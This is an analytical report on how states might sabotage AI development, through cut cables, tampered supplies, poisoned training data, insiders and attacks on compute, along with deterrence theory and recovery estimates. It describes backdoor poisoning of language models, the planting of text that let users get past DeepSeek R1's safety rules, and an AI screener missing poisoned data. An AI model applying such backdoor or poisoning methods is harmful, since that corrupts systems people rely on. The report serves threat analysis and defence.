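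An attacker would have reasons to hesitate. It would have to act long before the crisis in which it wanted the fault to appear, and the owner might replace the equipment by then. If anyone found the tampering, customers around the world might stop buying from the manufacturer, and the attacking state could lose far more in exports than it gained. But this kind of sabotage is hard to recognize, because a pump that fails from sabotage looks much like one that was badly made.

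### Corrupted training data

Developers take much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there in the hope that a developer will collect them. The attacker usually aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

The main policy study of the subject is by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*. They distinguish "model sabotage", which makes a model less capable, from "model subversion", which makes it work for the attacker. Both are integrity attacks because the model keeps running.

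In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models trained on more data needed almost the same number of malicious documents as smaller ones.

As an invented example, suppose a developer trains a model on a billion documents. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of them would need to plant a million, and somebody would probably notice. If 250 were enough, only one document in four million would be bad, and a team that read a million at random would have about a 78% chance of finding none of the bad ones. Doubling the collection would double the number the attacker had to plant in the first case, but in the second case 250 would still be enough, and they would be even harder to find.

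The claim that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model "of any size" is an extrapolation, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a frontier model. A separate study of 24 frontier models found that larger ones learn malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones, which makes the claim more plausible but doesn't test the 250 figure. A real attacker, unlike an experimenter, also can't ensure that the poisoned documents get past the developer's filters and into the training set. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, and they are unsure whether it could produce anything more sophisticated than a simple backdoor.

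The only public case outside the laboratory is from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. The researcher worked alone and had no inside access. A model that ignores its safety rules still works, so the case shows that outsiders can influence training but not whether they could ruin it.

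Degrading a model's general ability may be harder than planting a hidden behavior in it. Developers test their models constantly, so they would notice a broad loss of ability and could use saved copies to find when it began. They would probably also spot crude changes to the weights. An attacker who swapped the whole model for a poisoned one would be harder to catch, but developers can guard against a swap by checking a digital fingerprint of the weights at each stage. Poisoning is therefore more useful to a state that wants to turn a rival's model against its owner than to one that only wants to slow the rival down.

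Banerjee and Aarne also mention that an attacker could slow a rival down by introducing bugs or inefficiencies into the systems that carry out the training. They leave this attack outside their study but call it quite plausible, especially in an intense race between the United States and China. It is close to the wasted six-month training run that a planner has to fear from the strongest attackers. Only argument supports this possibility, and this kind of attack would be the least likely to leave a public record.

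They also think that states are unlikely to invest much in sabotaging models at current levels of ability, because there is no urgent race to AGI and AI isn't yet essential to developing weapons. Both conditions could change quite quickly.

### Insiders

An insider mainly makes the other attacks more reliable. An employee may know what the data filters look for, whereas an outsider who plants documents on the internet can only hope they get through. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. They suspect that companies check this data less carefully than data from the internet.

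Better screening of training data might not be enough to catch a dishonest insider. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, researchers poisoned post-training data and asked a language model to screen it. The model failed to filter out the poisoned examples, even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what the resulting behaviour looked like. The finding is recent, and other kinds of defence may do better.

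Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. Employees who work for a foreign government risk prison under espionage law, which should deter many of them. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers overall, but states and insiders overlap as categories because an intelligence service can recruit an engineer. They also worry that executives might secretly make a powerful model loyal to themselves, which is a serious but domestic danger.

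The public evidence that foreign states have used insiders to sabotage AI is thin. In April 2026, a group of outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the incident isn't evidence that a state recruited anyone or that anyone damaged a model. If a recruited employee did damage a model, investigators might well identify the employee but never prove who had paid them.

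### Corrupted military and logistics software

Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and to plan the movement of supplies, and an enemy might gain more by corrupting these systems than by switching them off. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a particular marking on the battlefield and then fails to engage. They say that simple backdoors of this kind are already technically feasible, though this does not show that a state could get one into a real weapon.

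The most detailed public exploration of such an attack is an exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two US House committees. A bipartisan group of them played the US government. Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with China's forces effectively quarantining Taiwan during a huge military exercise. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the United States would need to send its own forces.

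Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten "attack surfaces". Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned the newer AI layer: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics software, and prompt injection (hiding instructions to an AI system in the material it reads). A side won a surface if it had three more tokens on it than its opponent.

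The game went through three moves:

1. The Americans spread their defences across old and new targets. Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while railways and airports kept working.
2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken kept attacking the ports and also went after logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and the government.
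3. The Americans kept defending a broad front. Red Kraken turned to AI-enabled logistics software that nobody was defending, and tried to corrupt the data used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and allocate scarce capacity.

CSIS points out that even a few days' delay at the ports would matter, because it would come just when Washington had to decide what was happening and mobilise. Congestion at a few terminals could spread to lorries, railways and warehouses. Corrupted scheduling data could be worse, because planners might act on it for days before noticing the errors.

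One exercise can't show how likely any of this is. The three to five days come from the game's assumptions, and nobody measured them at a port. The rules also favour the side that moves second. Suppose each side has 30 tokens (an invented number) and the defender puts three on each of ten surfaces. An attacker who can see this needs six tokens to win a surface, so it can win five without any skill. Red Kraken took the American moves into account when it chose its own, so some of its skill in finding undefended software may have come from the game's design. A real attacker would know less about the defences, although a good intelligence service would know something.

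CSIS concluded that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. That goes too far, since nobody knows what Beijing would have done. CSIS also says the attack on the ports resembled Volt Typhoon, but an agent trained only on documented Chinese operations is likely to produce similar attacks. Such an agent also can't learn from operations that were never discovered.

The exercise gives more convincing evidence about the defenders. A group of well-briefed legislators guarded the ports and hubs but left the software that runs them exposed. A government would make the same mistake if its list of assets contained only buildings. The opponent then did what NIST calls threat shifting. Repeating the game with other players and differently trained agents would show whether the pattern holds, and CSIS recommends further exercises that vary the warning time, the order of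 attacks and the risk of escalation.

### Evidence, warning and deniability side by side

The evidence column in this table follows from the cases above. The other two columns are judgements that assume an attacker tries to hide when possible.

| Way of attack | Evidence | Warning time | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and missiles | Seen against AI facilities, in open war | Days or weeks of rising danger, then hours at most | Low, after some early confusion |
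| Disruption through networks and control systems | Hidden access seen in American infrastructure; damage seen at other kinds of target | Possibly years if the defender finds the intruder, otherwise none | Fairly high |
| Cable cuts | Seen against similar targets | Hours, if someone is watching the ship | High in peacetime, because accidents happen |
| Tampering with supplies | Attempts on software suppliers seen; doctored AI hardware only argued | None, unless an inspection finds the fault | High, because sabotage can look like a defect |
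| Corrupted training data | Shown in research on models up to 13 billion parameters; one public case, by an individual | Weeks or months if tests catch it before release | High |
| Insiders | Misuse of access seen; sabotage for a foreign state only argued | Little | Low for the employee, high for the state |
| Corrupted military and logistics software | Explored in one exercise; simple backdoors feasible in research | Little, since wrong results may be the first sign | High until someone notices, and perhaps afterwards |

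## Judging who would attack, why and when

China, Russia, Iran and the United States already have the means for several of these attacks. Whether any of them would use those means is harder to judge, because it depends on what a government wants, what it believes about AI and what it stands to lose. Intentions can't be observed directly, but planners can do better than guess, because political scientists have spent decades studying why states strike first, and a government's speeches, budgets and past wars are evidence of its aims.

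### Three reasons to attack

A state might sabotage a rival's AI capacity to stop the rival from pulling ahead, to gain an advantage in a war it is fighting, or to pressure or punish the rival without going to war. The motive affects what the attacker hits, when it attacks, and whether it tries to hide its role. The entries below describe tendencies, and attackers will sometimes act differently.

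| Motive | Likely targets | Likely timing | Would the attacker hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Sites that train frontier models, and the people who run them | Before the rival reaches some feared level of ability | Yes if possible, to avoid retaliation |
| Advantage in war | Data centres, power and networks that support the enemy's forces or economy | The first days of a war, or whenever a target comes within reach | Seldom, once the fighting is open |
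| Coercion or retaliation short of war | Whatever is visible and painful to lose | During a dispute, or soon after an injury | Partly, since the victim has to know who did it but outsiders don't |

The 2026 strikes on data centres mostly fit the second row, although Iran and Ukraine were also retaliating. Iran's later threat to hit the Gulf's data centres if the war resumes belongs in the third row.

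None of these attacks looks preventive. The nearest precedents for preventive sabotage involve nuclear weapons programs. Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that states have used or considered nearly all the same methods against rivals developing nuclear weapons. Stuxnet is one example, but its target, Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do.

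An attacker can also have more than one motive. Mueller writes that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI played no part in starting the war. A government that already feared its rival's AI programme might see such a war as an opportunity to attack it. On one well-known account of 1914, the German leaders who wanted an early war still let Russia mobilise first so that Russia would be blamed.

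### Why a rising power's promises are hard to believe

War destroys things both sides want to keep, so two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), which still shapes the field, starts from the puzzle of why they go to war anyway. One of his explanations is private information. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney describes how each side knows its own strength and willingness to fight better than its opponent does, and has a reason to misrepresent both. AI probably makes this worse, because satellite images can show how many data centres a country has but not how good the models inside them are.

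Another of Fearon's explanations matters more for prevention. A state that is gaining power can't credibly promise not to use that power later.

An invented example shows how this can lead to war. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. War would cost each state 10, and the winner would get the whole territory. A now has a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

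Now suppose B will have a new weapon next year, which will cut A's chance of winning to 20%. A war over the remaining 90 would be worth only 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 to A, so B would have no reason to concede more. Even if B gave A all of this year's income, A would get 18 by waiting and 50 by fighting now. B would promise A 55 to avoid the war, but A can't hold B to that promise once B is stronger, so A attacks.

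Robert Powell showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that this kind of breakdown comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. Suppose A's chance of winning fell by four percentage points a year, reaching 20% after ten years. A war next year would still be worth 0.56 × 90 − 10 = 40.4 to A. If B also gave up this year's income, A could get 50.4 by waiting, slightly more than by fighting now. B can keep the peace this way each year, even though the total shift is the same as before.

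A state's fear of a rival's AI should depend heavily on how quickly AI could add to the rival's power. If AI spreads through an economy and an army over decades, the state that is behind has time to catch up or bargain. But it would have little reason to trust promises the rival made beforehand if the rival could turn a new model into overwhelming power within a year.

### A simplified test

The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether an attack would look worthwhile to a leader who is worried about a rival's AI. It is a teaching device, and its numbers are invented. An attack pays if **b × s × L > C**, where:

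- **b** is the chance, as the leader sees it, that the rival's lead will prove decisive
- **s** is the share of that danger the attack would remove
- **L** is the loss the leader fears if the rival's lead does prove decisive
- **C** is the cost of attacking, including retaliation

If s = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 10, a leader who puts b at 0.2 expects to gain 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. This is less than the cost of 10, so the leader does not attack. A leader who puts b at 0.5 expects to gain 15 and attacks. The tipping point is b = 1/3. The two leaders face the same rival programme and decide differently only because their beliefs differ.

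The other terms can matter just as much. Many attacks would only delay a rival, so s may be small. If s is 0.1, even a leader who is certain that the lead will be decisive expects to gain only 10, which is no more than the cost. But if the leader can find a deniable method that costs 2, the expected gain exceeds the cost whenever b is above 0.2. A preventive attacker may therefore prefer a modest, secret attack to a missile strike that would do far more damage.

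The test compares an attack only with doing nothing. A government that can steal or copy its rival's methods might remove more of the danger for less money, and without starting a conflict. An attack could also make the danger worse, and s negative, if the victim responded by putting its AI programme under military control and doubling the budget.

### Burdette and Demelash on AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war to AGI in more detail. They asked whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages or deny them to a rival, and worked through three scenarios. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes their four key variables in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*).

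The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. The danger is greater if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and greater still if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Clark adds that slow diffusion would lower the risk, since a country that is behind would feel less locked out. In the test, this variable affects both b and L.

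The next factor is how effective the available attacks are, which corresponds to s. A leader has to believe that force can prevent the shift. That is easier to believe if the rival's whole effort depends on two or three enormous sites than if it is spread among many.

The third variable is what the attacker could lose. Repairs and lost trade count, but escalation matters most, because an attack that leads to a general war could cause the ruin it was meant to prevent.

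The fourth is how inevitable leaders think a conflict is, including their fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without using force. A state can accept being overtaken by a country it doesn't expect to fight. Britain let the United States overtake it around the turn of the twentieth century without going to war.

All four conditions must hold at once before an attack makes sense, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion, though its comparison concerns preventive "attacks" rather than the working paper's preventive "war".

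That change of wording matters to a planner because a low probability of war doesn't imply a low probability of covert sabotage, which requires less of the attacker and may never lead to open fighting. A monopoly could encourage a preventive attack because a country that already has AGI knows the technology works and may think itself better protected against retaliation. This is a little surprising, since the usual fear is of a desperate state that is falling behind. If the United States gets AGI first, it could be the preventive attacker to worry about.

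*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed MAIM, takes the danger much more seriously. The two groups disagree largely about the first variable, on which nobody has direct evidence because AGI's effect on power is still a forecast.

### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon argued that the fear behind a preventive attack on AI would be largely mistaken, at least between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he wrote that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence only by giving its owner either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

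The first strike would have to catch submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker couldn't rehearse them realistically. In a made-up example, a plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only about 37% of the time. The defender can make the attack harder by building decoys, disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks, or choosing among plans by tossing a coin. Even a superintelligent computer couldn't predict the toss, because it would have no way of getting the information it needed.

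Fearon sees a perfect missile shield as no more likely, and it wouldn't be enough anyway. Russia is already developing a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities the way criminals smuggle drugs.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons affect the balance of power. The country has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A side that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid one with stronger conventional forces. So even a country that AGI had made vastly richer could not safely invade China or the United States.

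In the test, this argument reduces b and raises C. Suppose an open attack on a nuclear power carries a 5% chance of nuclear war, which would be a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. That adds 50 to C, while b × s × L is at most 30 even if the leader is certain. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar view and gives the conditions behind it: hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, launching them is easier than stopping them, and one successful hit could be intolerable.

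Fearon allows for some exceptions. AGI might help a country seize territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital, and better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. AGI could also provoke a costly nuclear arms race even if it never made a first strike possible. His argument is little comfort to countries such as Japan and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on an ally's.

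Mueller's chapter in the same collection starts instead from the concern that leaders act on their expectations of AGI, which may be wrong. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and he can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. He also thinks the American government is unlikely to calm such fears, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make AGI sound as momentous as possible.

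The record of preventive wars supports him. *Putin's Preventive War*, an article on the invasion of Ukraine, gives as examples China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of the weapons the United States said it feared. In Korea, China had no nuclear weapons but attacked the forces of the United States, which had hundreds, so fear of nuclear retaliation doesn't always stop a government that feels threatened at its border.

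*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in a series of RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. It also reports that carrying this out would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These were role-playing games, and "more aggressive" doesn't necessarily mean an attack. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish summary of a RAND paper, suggests that doubts about AGI could either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

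Fearon and Mueller could both be right, since one writes about what AGI can do and the other about what people think it can do. How much this difference matters to a planner depends on the kind of attack. Nuclear retaliation is a danger today, whatever anyone believes about AGI, so it should deter most leaders from bombing a nuclear power's data centres. The exception is a leader convinced that AGI will soon make his own nuclear weapons useless, a case Miles Brundage also warns about in the collection. The nuclear threat matters much less for covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to blame and is very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a failed training run. Beliefs about AGI could therefore decide whether a leader orders sabotage.

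### What Beijing, Moscow and Tehran seem to want

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for expecting Chinese sabotage into two steps, either of which could fail. China would have to expect that an American monopoly on artificial superintelligence (ASI) would leave it almost powerless, and then act on that expectation.

China's government thinks AI is important. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping describing technology as "the main arena of international competition". The latest Five-Year Plan puts AI at the top of its list of frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy, and the army is working towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare".

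But a government can want a great deal of AI without believing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examined China's policy from four perspectives and found a mixed picture. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. Much of the official effort goes instead into adoption, including AI Plus, a programme to spread existing AI through government and industry.

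The behaviour of Chinese companies also suggests that b is fairly low in Beijing. Leading developers give away the weights of their models, and it would be odd for a government to allow this if it thought a decisive weapon was close. According to Remler, Chinese developers also train models on the outputs of better American ones, so a setback for the American laboratories would deprive them of a source of training data. This fits Mueller's suggestion that China might prefer to follow close behind and then put the technology to use faster than the Americans. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

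American researchers made these judgements largely from public documents, and Beijing's private view could be different or change quickly. For now, a war over Taiwan is the more plausible occasion for a Chinese attack. Volt Typhoon's presence in American power and water systems fits preparation for such a war better than preparation for a preventive attack on American AI, because disrupting those systems would hinder mobilisation whether or not they supplied any data centres.

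Russia has shown that it will attack data centres in wartime, and Western officials accuse it of sabotage across Europe in peacetime. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that Putin invaded Ukraine because he believed its membership of NATO would tip the balance against Russia for good, and he saw a brief opportunity to prevent that. If that is right, Russia will go to war over a feared shift in power, but there is little public sign that it fears American AI in the same way. Its large nuclear arsenal gives it less reason to, if Fearon is right. A Western planner has more reason to expect Russian sabotage as punishment for helping Ukraine or as preparation for a wider war.

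Iran's aims are easier to infer because it has announced some of them. It makes its threats conditional and stresses the economic damage, which suggests it wants to deter an attack or increase the harm an attacker would suffer. Iran has no realistic prospect of matching American AI and would gain little from delaying one training run. But it has already hit data centres once, so it is probably the most likely of the three to attack them soon.

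Beijing has to make the same estimate about Washington, and it has some reason to worry. CNAS recommends that the American government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Although this is a think tank's advice and not government policy, a Chinese analyst who read it alongside Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about monopolies might well raise their estimate of b × s × L for the United States.

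The timing of a preventive attack is the hardest part to judge. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. The country that is behind would be most tempted to attack in the second phase, and the country with a monopoly in the third. But CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart because nobody may know exactly when AGI arrives. Without an obvious last moment to act, a fearful government could strike years too early or delay until it was too late.

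### Signs that would change the estimate

A planner can still watch for things that would make an attack more or less likely. The table applies to any rival, and its last column gives the most innocent explanation for each sign.

| Sign | Effect on the estimate | Why | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders start to describe AGI as decisive and irreversible | Raises | b and L have gone up | Speeches meant to win funding |
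| The rival loses access to foreign chips and models | Raises | It can no longer rely on following close behind | None needed, since this is often the defender's own policy |
| Intruders appear in utilities that serve frontier training sites | Raises | They have little there to steal | General preparation for war, with no interest in AI |
| The rival disperses its own data centres and stockpiles parts | Raises slightly | Retaliation would hurt it less | Ordinary prudence |
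| Someone finds a reliable way to track submarines or mobile launchers | Raises | Nuclear deterrence looks less permanent | Research aimed at defence |
| A crisis begins over Taiwan or in the Gulf | Raises sharply | The wartime motive applies | Brinkmanship that both sides expect to end |
| The rival's companies keep publishing weights and copying the leader | Lowers | The rival gains from the leader's progress | Commercial habit, which the government could end |
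| Talks on AI produce a channel that both sides use | Lowers | Conflict looks less inevitable | Diplomacy for show |

Among these signs, actions that cost money or give up an advantage are stronger evidence than speeches, because a government planning an attack would have every reason to sound calm. In May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which is mildly encouraging. It would be much more encouraging if both sides used the channel to explain an alarming incident. Public rhetoric matters too. According to a publication from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describing AI as a "race" makes cooperation politically difficult because each step towards cooperation looks like a concession.

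Even a good warning sign changes the estimate less than people tend to expect. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain rival is planning to sabotage its AI this year. It then finds intruders in the power company that supplies its biggest training site. It would find them in 80% of years with such a plan, and in 20% of years without one, when the rival was only spying or preparing for some other conflict. Out of 1,000 years, 16 would have both a plan and intruders, and 196 would have intruders but no plan. The chance that a plan exists is therefore 16 in 212, or about 7.5%. That is almost four times the original estimate, but an attack is still unlikely.

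A second sign of an attack adds little evidence if it has the same cause as the first. After a ban on chip exports, for example, angry speeches and stockpiling would probably appear together whether or not anyone was planning an attack.

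## Estimating how far an attack would set a country back

If an attack destroyed half of a country's AI chips, the recovery time would depend less on the number of chips lost than on how fast new ones arrived. The world's stock of AI chips is growing so quickly that a country could replace even enormous losses within a year if its suppliers kept delivering. If the attack also crippled the suppliers, replacing the same losses could take years.

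### From lost chips to lost months

The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks how much compute exists and who uses it, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and expects similar growth in 2026. It estimates that the compute in operation at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips.

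Suppose a country's compute also triples every year, and call today's amount 1. If **g** is the yearly growth factor, the country plans to have g^t after **t** years. Now an attack destroys a share **f** of what it has today. If all the chips on order still arrive, the country will have g^t − f after t years. It is back to its old level when that equals 1, which happens after

**t = ln(1 + f) / ln(g)** years,

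where ln is the natural logarithm. If the attack also cuts the production of new chips by the same share, the country has only (1 − f) × g^t, and regaining the old level takes

**t = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(g)** years.

The table gives the results in months. The slower growth rate comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected that each year chip production would grow 1.65-fold and the average chip would become 1.35 times as powerful.

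| Share destroyed | Deliveries continue, 3-fold growth | Deliveries continue, 2.25-fold growth | Production falls too, 3-fold growth | Production falls too, 2.25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Nine-tenths | 7 | 9 | 25 | 34 |

A country that regains its old level of compute is still behind its plan, because it would have kept growing without the attack. If it loses nine-tenths of its compute when it had been growing threefold a year, then on the day after the attack it has as much as it had 25 months earlier. If deliveries continue, it is about four months behind its plan after a year and about one month behind after two, because the new chips soon outnumber the ones it lost. If production has also fallen by nine-tenths, it stays 25 months behind for as long as production stays down.

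These results depend on the boom continuing. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, replacing half the chips would take a full year even if every delivery arrived on time. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and that rapid growth is not guaranteed after 2026. An attack might also slow growth by frightening off investors and insurers, unless the government paid for rebuilding.

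### Why losing suppliers is worse

An attack may damage data centres and suppliers unequally. If the supply of new chips falls by a share **h**, the time to regain the old level of compute is ln(1 + f/(1 − h)) / ln(g). With threefold growth, a country needs about 11 months if it loses nine-tenths of its compute and half its supply of new chips, but about 20 months if it loses half its compute and nine-tenths of its supply. Yandex is closer to the second case because Russia has trouble buying the American chips it would need as replacements.

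A country could suffer badly without losing any data centres. If nine-tenths of its new chips stopped coming, it would take about 33 months to triple its compute instead of 12, a delay that a threat model counting only damaged buildings would miss.

The length of a chip shortage is very uncertain. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much gloomier one that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Because the second figure is nine times the first, a planner who wants a better estimate of the damage should probably study chip factories before data centres.

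The shortage would also affect both countries. China depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and the essay tentatively suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage. If each country fell two years behind its plans, neither would have gained on the other. A government worried about a race should therefore estimate the change in its lead as well as its own delay.

New chips also need a working data centre. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave said it took about three months to get delivered hardware working, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But those times assume a finished building with enough power. As Help Net Security explains, the densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling, and older data centres can't run them without rebuilding. If an attack wrecked the substations and cooling plants, chips might arrive on schedule and sit in a warehouse.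 The delay would then depend on the part that takes longest to replace, which may well be a transformer.

The formulas can also roughly estimate the effect of quieter sabotage. If an intruder made a country's training systems waste a tenth of their compute without anyone noticing, the loss would be equivalent to a delay of about five weeks. An intruder could cause a much longer delay by misleading researchers into abandoning a good method or spending months on a bad one, but formulas based on chips would not measure that delay.

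### A model of strikes on AI compute

A more elaborate model from 2026 estimates how much open attacks on compute would delay American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It begins with a target, the amount of "effective compute" needed to train a model of some feared level of ability. Effective compute means physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a developer that finds a method twice as good needs only half as many chips. The model then takes these steps:

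1. It projects how many chips each country will have, using the AI 2027 forecast for growth and Epoch AI's data for how the chips are divided among sites. It puts China's share of the world total at about 14%, falling to 9% by the time of the attack.
2. It estimates how quickly software will improve, given the compute available for research.
3. It removes the chips that an attack would destroy or prevent from being made.
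4. It compares the date when the country would reach the target after the attack with the date it would have reached it otherwise.

The attacks come in three sizes.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centres, or the chip supply chain, but not both | Destroying data centres alone makes little difference, even at 90% of present compute; the greatest delay from destroying the supply chain is nearly ten times as long, but this works best early |
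| Medium | Data centres and supply chain together | The greatest delay is not much longer, but the attack stays effective for more of the development period |
| Maximal | 90% of compute at the start, then 90% of whatever the country adds each month | Much longer delays, at the price of a continuing war |

The data-centre result follows the logic of the simple formula, since new chips quickly make up for the loss of old ones. Attacks on the supply chain become less useful as development goes on because the country has already installed most of the compute it needs.

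An attack in the last year before superintelligence does not cause a delay of more than three years in any of the scenarios. Earlier attacks can cause longer delays. In one run, a 90% cut in the leading laboratory's present and future compute, combined with an attack on the supply chain, delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years when the attack came early and by six months when it came near the end. The general estimate is still a delay of one to five years, which would require strikes on several dozen sites.

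A government that suffered an attack could reduce the delay by pooling its surviving compute. Plenty would be available, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Separate Epoch AI figures show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total, so the American government could locate most of the chips by contacting those five companies.

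A government could reduce the setback to its leading laboratory by giving it a larger share of the surviving compute. In an invented example, a country has 100 units of compute and its leading laboratory uses 15 of them. An attack destroys 80 units, spread evenly, which leaves the laboratory with 3 and the country with 20. If the government then gives the laboratory nine-tenths of what survives, the laboratory has 18 units, more than it had before the attack.

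The 2026 model uses the same nine-tenths assumption and also assumes that the laboratory stops serving customers, which frees more compute for research. Pooling then nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. After some attacks on the supply chain alone, the leading laboratory could have more compute than if nobody had attacked. But banks, hospitals and perhaps the armed forces would lose AI services so that one laboratory could continue its research. Chips of different makes in scattered buildings would also work together less well than a purpose-built cluster, so the offset is probably smaller in practice.

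The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions about software. Suppose a project needs 100 times its present effective compute, its number of chips triples each year, and an attack destroys 90% of its chips and cuts production of new ones by 90%.

| Software progress | Time needed without an attack | Delay caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 months | 25 months |
| Efficiency triples each year, before and after the attack | 25 months | 13 months |
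| Efficiency triples each year, but grows only 1.7-fold a year after the attack | 25 months | 25 months |

In the second row, better software makes up for many of the missing chips. In the third, researchers need chips to test their ideas, so an attack on hardware also slows software progress. Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. In another calculation from 2026, a laboratory with a tenth of its research compute would progress about six times more slowly, with a plausible range from 3.5 to 8. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. The calculation assumes compute stays at the reduced level, so it applies to a country that can't rebuild.

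The strike model is one researcher's work. It covers only physical attacks on compute, and assumes that the victim keeps racing and finds the money to rebuild. It doesn't estimate how long a country would need to recover from cyberattacks or from losing key researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and considers it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The three-year limit seems to result from rapid growth in chips and software. If either slowed sharply, the limit would no longer hold.

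### What sabotage did to nuclear programmes

Past attacks on nuclear programmes show how long the delays lasted in practice and whether the victim responded by trying harder.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower technical route towards a bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and only its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask how long the raid delayed Iraq's weapons programme, because the raid helped to create it.

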